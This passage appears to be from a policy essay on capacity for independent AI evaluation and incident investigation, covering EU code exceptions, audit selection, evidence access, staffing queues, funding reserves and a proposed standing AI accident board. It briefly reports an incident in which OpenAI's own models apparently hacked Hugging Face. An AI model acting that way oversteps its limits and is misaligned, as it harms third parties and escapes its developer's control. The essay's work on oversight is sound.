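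The two exceptions can also combine. A model released after a failed search for outside evaluators can apparently serve as the reference model for a later one, because the developer has completed the code's risk assessment and submitted its report. If the later model is no more capable, it could qualify as similarly safe, and outsiders would have tested neither model before release. The Commission could prevent this by accepting only reference models that outsiders have evaluated. This gap matters less for the most advanced models, since each is usually more capable than the last.

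The number of developers covered will affect how often searches fail. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the AI Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If it did and the supply of evaluators had not kept up, failed searches could become routine. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Some of those people would have to check whether developers had really searched.

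According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, an earlier draft called for independent testing before deployment by evaluators such as the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final appendix doesn't name the AI Office as a tester, although the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models.

A developer would gain much less from failing to find a private evaluator if that failure automatically led to an official evaluation. The AI Office would need staff for these evaluations. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support private assessors with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding governments' own ability to test models.

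### Choosing what to leave unexamined

When evaluators can't examine everything, Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for choosing what to examine, so that evaluators don't impose their own priorities. Their proposed criteria include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and whether people can challenge its decisions.

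Choosing by severity directs experts to the worst known dangers. If regulators consider only how much harm a single disaster could do, they will leave out systems that do smaller harm to many people, such as software that wrongly rejects benefit claims. They will also leave out dangers nobody has thought of. For example, a list of priorities for face-recognition software written before *Gender Shades* might not have included differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

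Random selection gives every system some chance of an assessment, and no developer can be sure of avoiding one. But it can easily miss the most dangerous system. Suppose evaluators can examine eight of 40 new models, and four of the 40 have a serious flaw. The chance that a random choice misses all four is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 39%

Any particular model has an 80% chance of not being examined. A regulator that can examine eight models could choose six by severity and two at random. The random choices would sometimes reveal a problem in a group of systems that everyone had considered safe, and the regulator could then change its priorities.

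Lawmakers can also postpone the audit requirement. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors time to train, but it means that for almost 18 months the law requires no audit of any risk it covers. Developers may retire some of the models they use in that period before anyone audits them. If AI keeps improving quickly, those models will also be more capable than the ones that led lawmakers to act.

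A late start increases capacity only if someone uses the time to build it. With six months of on-the-job training, 18 months is enough for three groups of trainees if they are funded from the beginning. Lawmakers could also stagger the start, with the largest developer's first audit in 2027 and the others over the following year. This would put the greatest risks first.

### When there is not enough evidence

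Even when evaluators are available, they may be unable to reach a conclusion because the company hasn't given them the evidence they need. Kalkar and colleagues propose that "insufficient evidence" be a valid finding, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information. The evaluation report would distinguish what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a set of safety records will cause it to fail an assessment. If the evaluator has to base its judgment only on what it receives, the company has a 70% chance of passing with the records and is almost certain to pass without them. If missing records lead to a finding of insufficient evidence, and the law treats that finding like a failure, the company can't pass without handing them over.

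A finding of "insufficient evidence" works only if it has consequences. If a company can release its model anyway, it may prefer that finding to a detailed account of a flaw. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority to settle disputes over access. Its binding decisions would also protect companies from unreasonable demands.

Sometimes the organization under assessment doesn't control the information evaluators need. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data about an algorithm the agency used. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely way, which impeded later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share information with evaluators who assess a customer's use of their product.

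Evaluators should also record why the evidence was insufficient. It would be unfair to penalise a company because its evaluator ran out of time. But a company can cause that problem by delivering all its records on the last day, so the rules need a deadline for handing them over. If evaluators reported separately how often they lacked time and how often they lacked access, regulators could see whether to hire more people or enforce the access rules.

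### Six extra requests

In the earlier invented example, a team at 80% utilisation took 120 weeks to clear six extra requests. The team could clear them sooner by adding staff or taking on less routine work.

| Response | Assessments the team can finish per week | Routine requests per week | Spare capacity per week | Time to clear six extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 120 weeks |
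| 40% more capacity | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 40 weeks |
| Half the routine load | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40 weeks |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 24 weeks |

Adding 40% to capacity and halving the routine load both triple the spare capacity, so they shorten the clearing time by the same amount. But halving the load means turning away four routine assessments over the 40 weeks. If the regulator cancels them, four systems go unexamined. If it postpones them, the team needs another 80 weeks at the normal rate to catch up, which brings the total back to 120 weeks.

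Postponing routine work lets the team deal with the most urgent cases first, but the team needs more people or faster methods to finish more assessments.

The extra capacity also has to be ready when the requests arrive. If the team started recruiting only then, and new staff took 26 weeks to become useful, the backlog would shrink by only 1.3 assessments in that time. Clearing the other 4.7 would take another 31 weeks, for a total of about 57 weeks instead of 40. It would take even longer if experienced evaluators had to stop work to train the new staff.

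### Money, contracts and people held ready

The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would include a protected reserve for investigating incidents, repeating evaluations and checking fixes. The fund would release this money when documented evidence met set conditions, and neither the companies that paid nor the original evaluators could veto the work. The law would also have to settle how companies refill the reserve, what happens to unused money and what to do if the fund becomes insolvent.

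The reserve would not have to be very large. Investigating five serious incidents, with three people spending three months on each, would take 975 person-days, as estimated earlier. At $500,000 per person a year, the labour would cost about $2.2 million. If each investigation also used $400,000 of AI analysis, the total would be about $4.2 million.

But a reserve of money is useful only if there are people to hire. The low estimate of supply is equivalent to eight full-time evaluators outside government. Five teams of three would need 15 people, so the fund might only be able to hire evaluators away from other assessments.

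Agreements signed before an incident can save time and improve the terms of an investigation. Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI quickly, eight days after it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But an agreement signed before the attack could have covered OpenAI's safeguards, which their terms excluded, and required the company to keep the main model available for tests. It could also have specified which computers and AI tools investigators could use and who could approve redactions.

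Developers that sign the EU's code must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, although the code doesn't clearly require them to keep a working copy of the model. They must also send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. That report could put investigators on alert.

The investigators would still depend on the company to notice the incident. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, which by then had already contacted the FBI. Victims therefore also need a way to call in investigators.

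Several organisations could also share a list of people on call. METR and Redwood assembled a joint team at short notice, and Brundage and colleagues favour groups of auditors from different organisations when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. Developers could do security checks on everyone on the list in advance.

The list would need to be much longer than the team. If each person had a 50% chance of being free, an organiser would need nine names to have a 91% chance of finding three. This assumes their schedules are unrelated. In a surge, several developers might call on the same people at once, which would lower the chance. Conflicts of interest and the need for particular skills would lower it further.

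Investigators can save some time by reviewing a company's inquiry instead of running their own. METR would prefer independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, but accepts an in-depth review as the minimum. A review takes fewer people, but the company chooses which leads to follow, and the reviewers may not learn about the leads it didn't pursue.

### A permanent investigator

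A standing body could be modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has permanent investigators and a "go team" of specialists on call for major accidents. The board can demand records and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge, but the board writes the conclusions. Companies can more easily be frank with it because it doesn't regulate the industry and litigants can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

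Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation want something similar for AI. One reader, commenting on the online version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called for a neutral party with "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". If OpenAI would not allow this, the reader wanted lawmakers to consider compulsory investigations above a set severity.

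A permanent AI investigator could examine a company's safeguards without negotiating the scope. It could also compare incidents at different developers, which is hard for a team that one company invites for a few days. Between incidents, its staff could improve their methods and check whether companies had carried out earlier recommendations. Its main work would begin after something had gone wrong, so models would still need evaluations before release.

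Hiring would be difficult. The experts who drafted the EU code say the UK AI Security Institute recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using its own headhunters, who travelled to California, and by paying technical staff much more than government usually does. They thought that the EU's ordinary procedures would lose such people to employers like the British institute.

A government body can also lose its independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had recently received requests to report informally to a White House office. An AI accident board would need protection from this kind of pressure, such as fixed terms for its members and a legal right to publish. Otherwise a government could discourage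 it from investigating a favoured company or publishing an embarrassing report about the government's use of AI.

### What idle capacity costs

These estimates use the earlier figure of $500,000 per person a year. They leave out offices and computing, except for the AI analysis in the money reserve.

| Arrangement | Assumed size | Cost if nothing happens | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money reserve | Five three-month investigations | $4.2 million set aside but not spent | Developers, through compulsory fees |
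| People on call | Nine people, each with a standby fee worth 20% of their annual cost | $0.9 million a year | The pooled fund or donors |
| Permanent investigator | 15 people, enough for five teams of three | $7.5 million a year | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |

If ten developers shared the cost of the permanent investigator equally, each would pay $750,000 a year, which is little compared with what they spend on AI. The shortage of specialists is a bigger problem, because fifteen people waiting for an incident can't assess new models.

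Staff would waste less time if they worked on routine assessments until an incident occurred. In the queue example, giving a team of six 40% more capacity would require 2.4 extra people and cost $1.2 million a year. In normal times, this would reduce the team's utilisation from 80% to 57% and its average wait from 16 weeks to just under four. The manager would then have to avoid filling the spare time with new commitments to keep it available for the next incident.

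Having no spare capacity causes problems even when there is no emergency. The experts behind the EU code observed in 2025 that the AI Office's few staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They proposed a separate unit to do this.

Developers have the strongest obligation to pay for incident investigations, because their products create the need. Taxpayers would also benefit, and some public money could make an investigator less dependent on the industry. It seems better for the government to collect regular fees from all developers in advance than to charge only the company that had the incident. Charging only that company would mean careful developers paid nothing, but it would also give the company another reason to keep the incident quiet.
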